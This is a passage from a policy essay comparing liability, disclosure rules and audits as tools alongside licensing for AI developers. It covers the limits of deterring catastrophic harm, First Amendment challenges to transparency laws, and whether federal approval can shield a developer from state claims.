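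Liability is a weaker deterrent against catastrophes because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion considers a release with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $2 billion, so it has reason to spend too little on prevention. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but insurers have no accident records to base prices on. The American nuclear industry has both licences and liability, and its operators jointly provide about $16 billion to compensate victims of an accident.

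Disclosure rules cost less than licences and may be easier to defend in court. In March 2026, a court found that a California law requiring developers to describe their training data probably did not violate the First Amendment, because it gave information to potential customers (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). But Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that state disclosure rules may still face constitutional problems. A report on catastrophic risk is also less obviously consumer information than a list of data sources, so the court's reasoning may not apply to it.

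| Tool | When it acts | Could it prevent a first catastrophe? | What it adds to a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | After harm | Only by deterrence, which weakens once damage exceeds the company's assets | Compensation, and cover for harms too small or varied to license |
| Disclosure | When the developer publishes | Only if someone else acts on the information | Evidence for regulators, courts and customers |
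| Audit | At intervals | Only if a bad report leads to an order | A check that the developer keeps the promises behind its permission |

All three can cover companies that a licence would miss, including those whose models fall below the compute threshold. They also work better together. A victim can use a published safety framework in court to show that the developer broke its own rules, and an auditor can check whether the developer's staff follow the framework.

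A licence can weaken liability, however, if the developer can use it as a defence. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter blocked a patient's main state-law claims against its maker. A year later it let a musician who had lost an arm keep the damages she had won from a drug company, even though the Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug's warning label. The medical device statute expressly overrode conflicting state requirements, but the drug statute did not. If Congress wants AI developers to remain liable after they get permission, it should say so in the licensing law.
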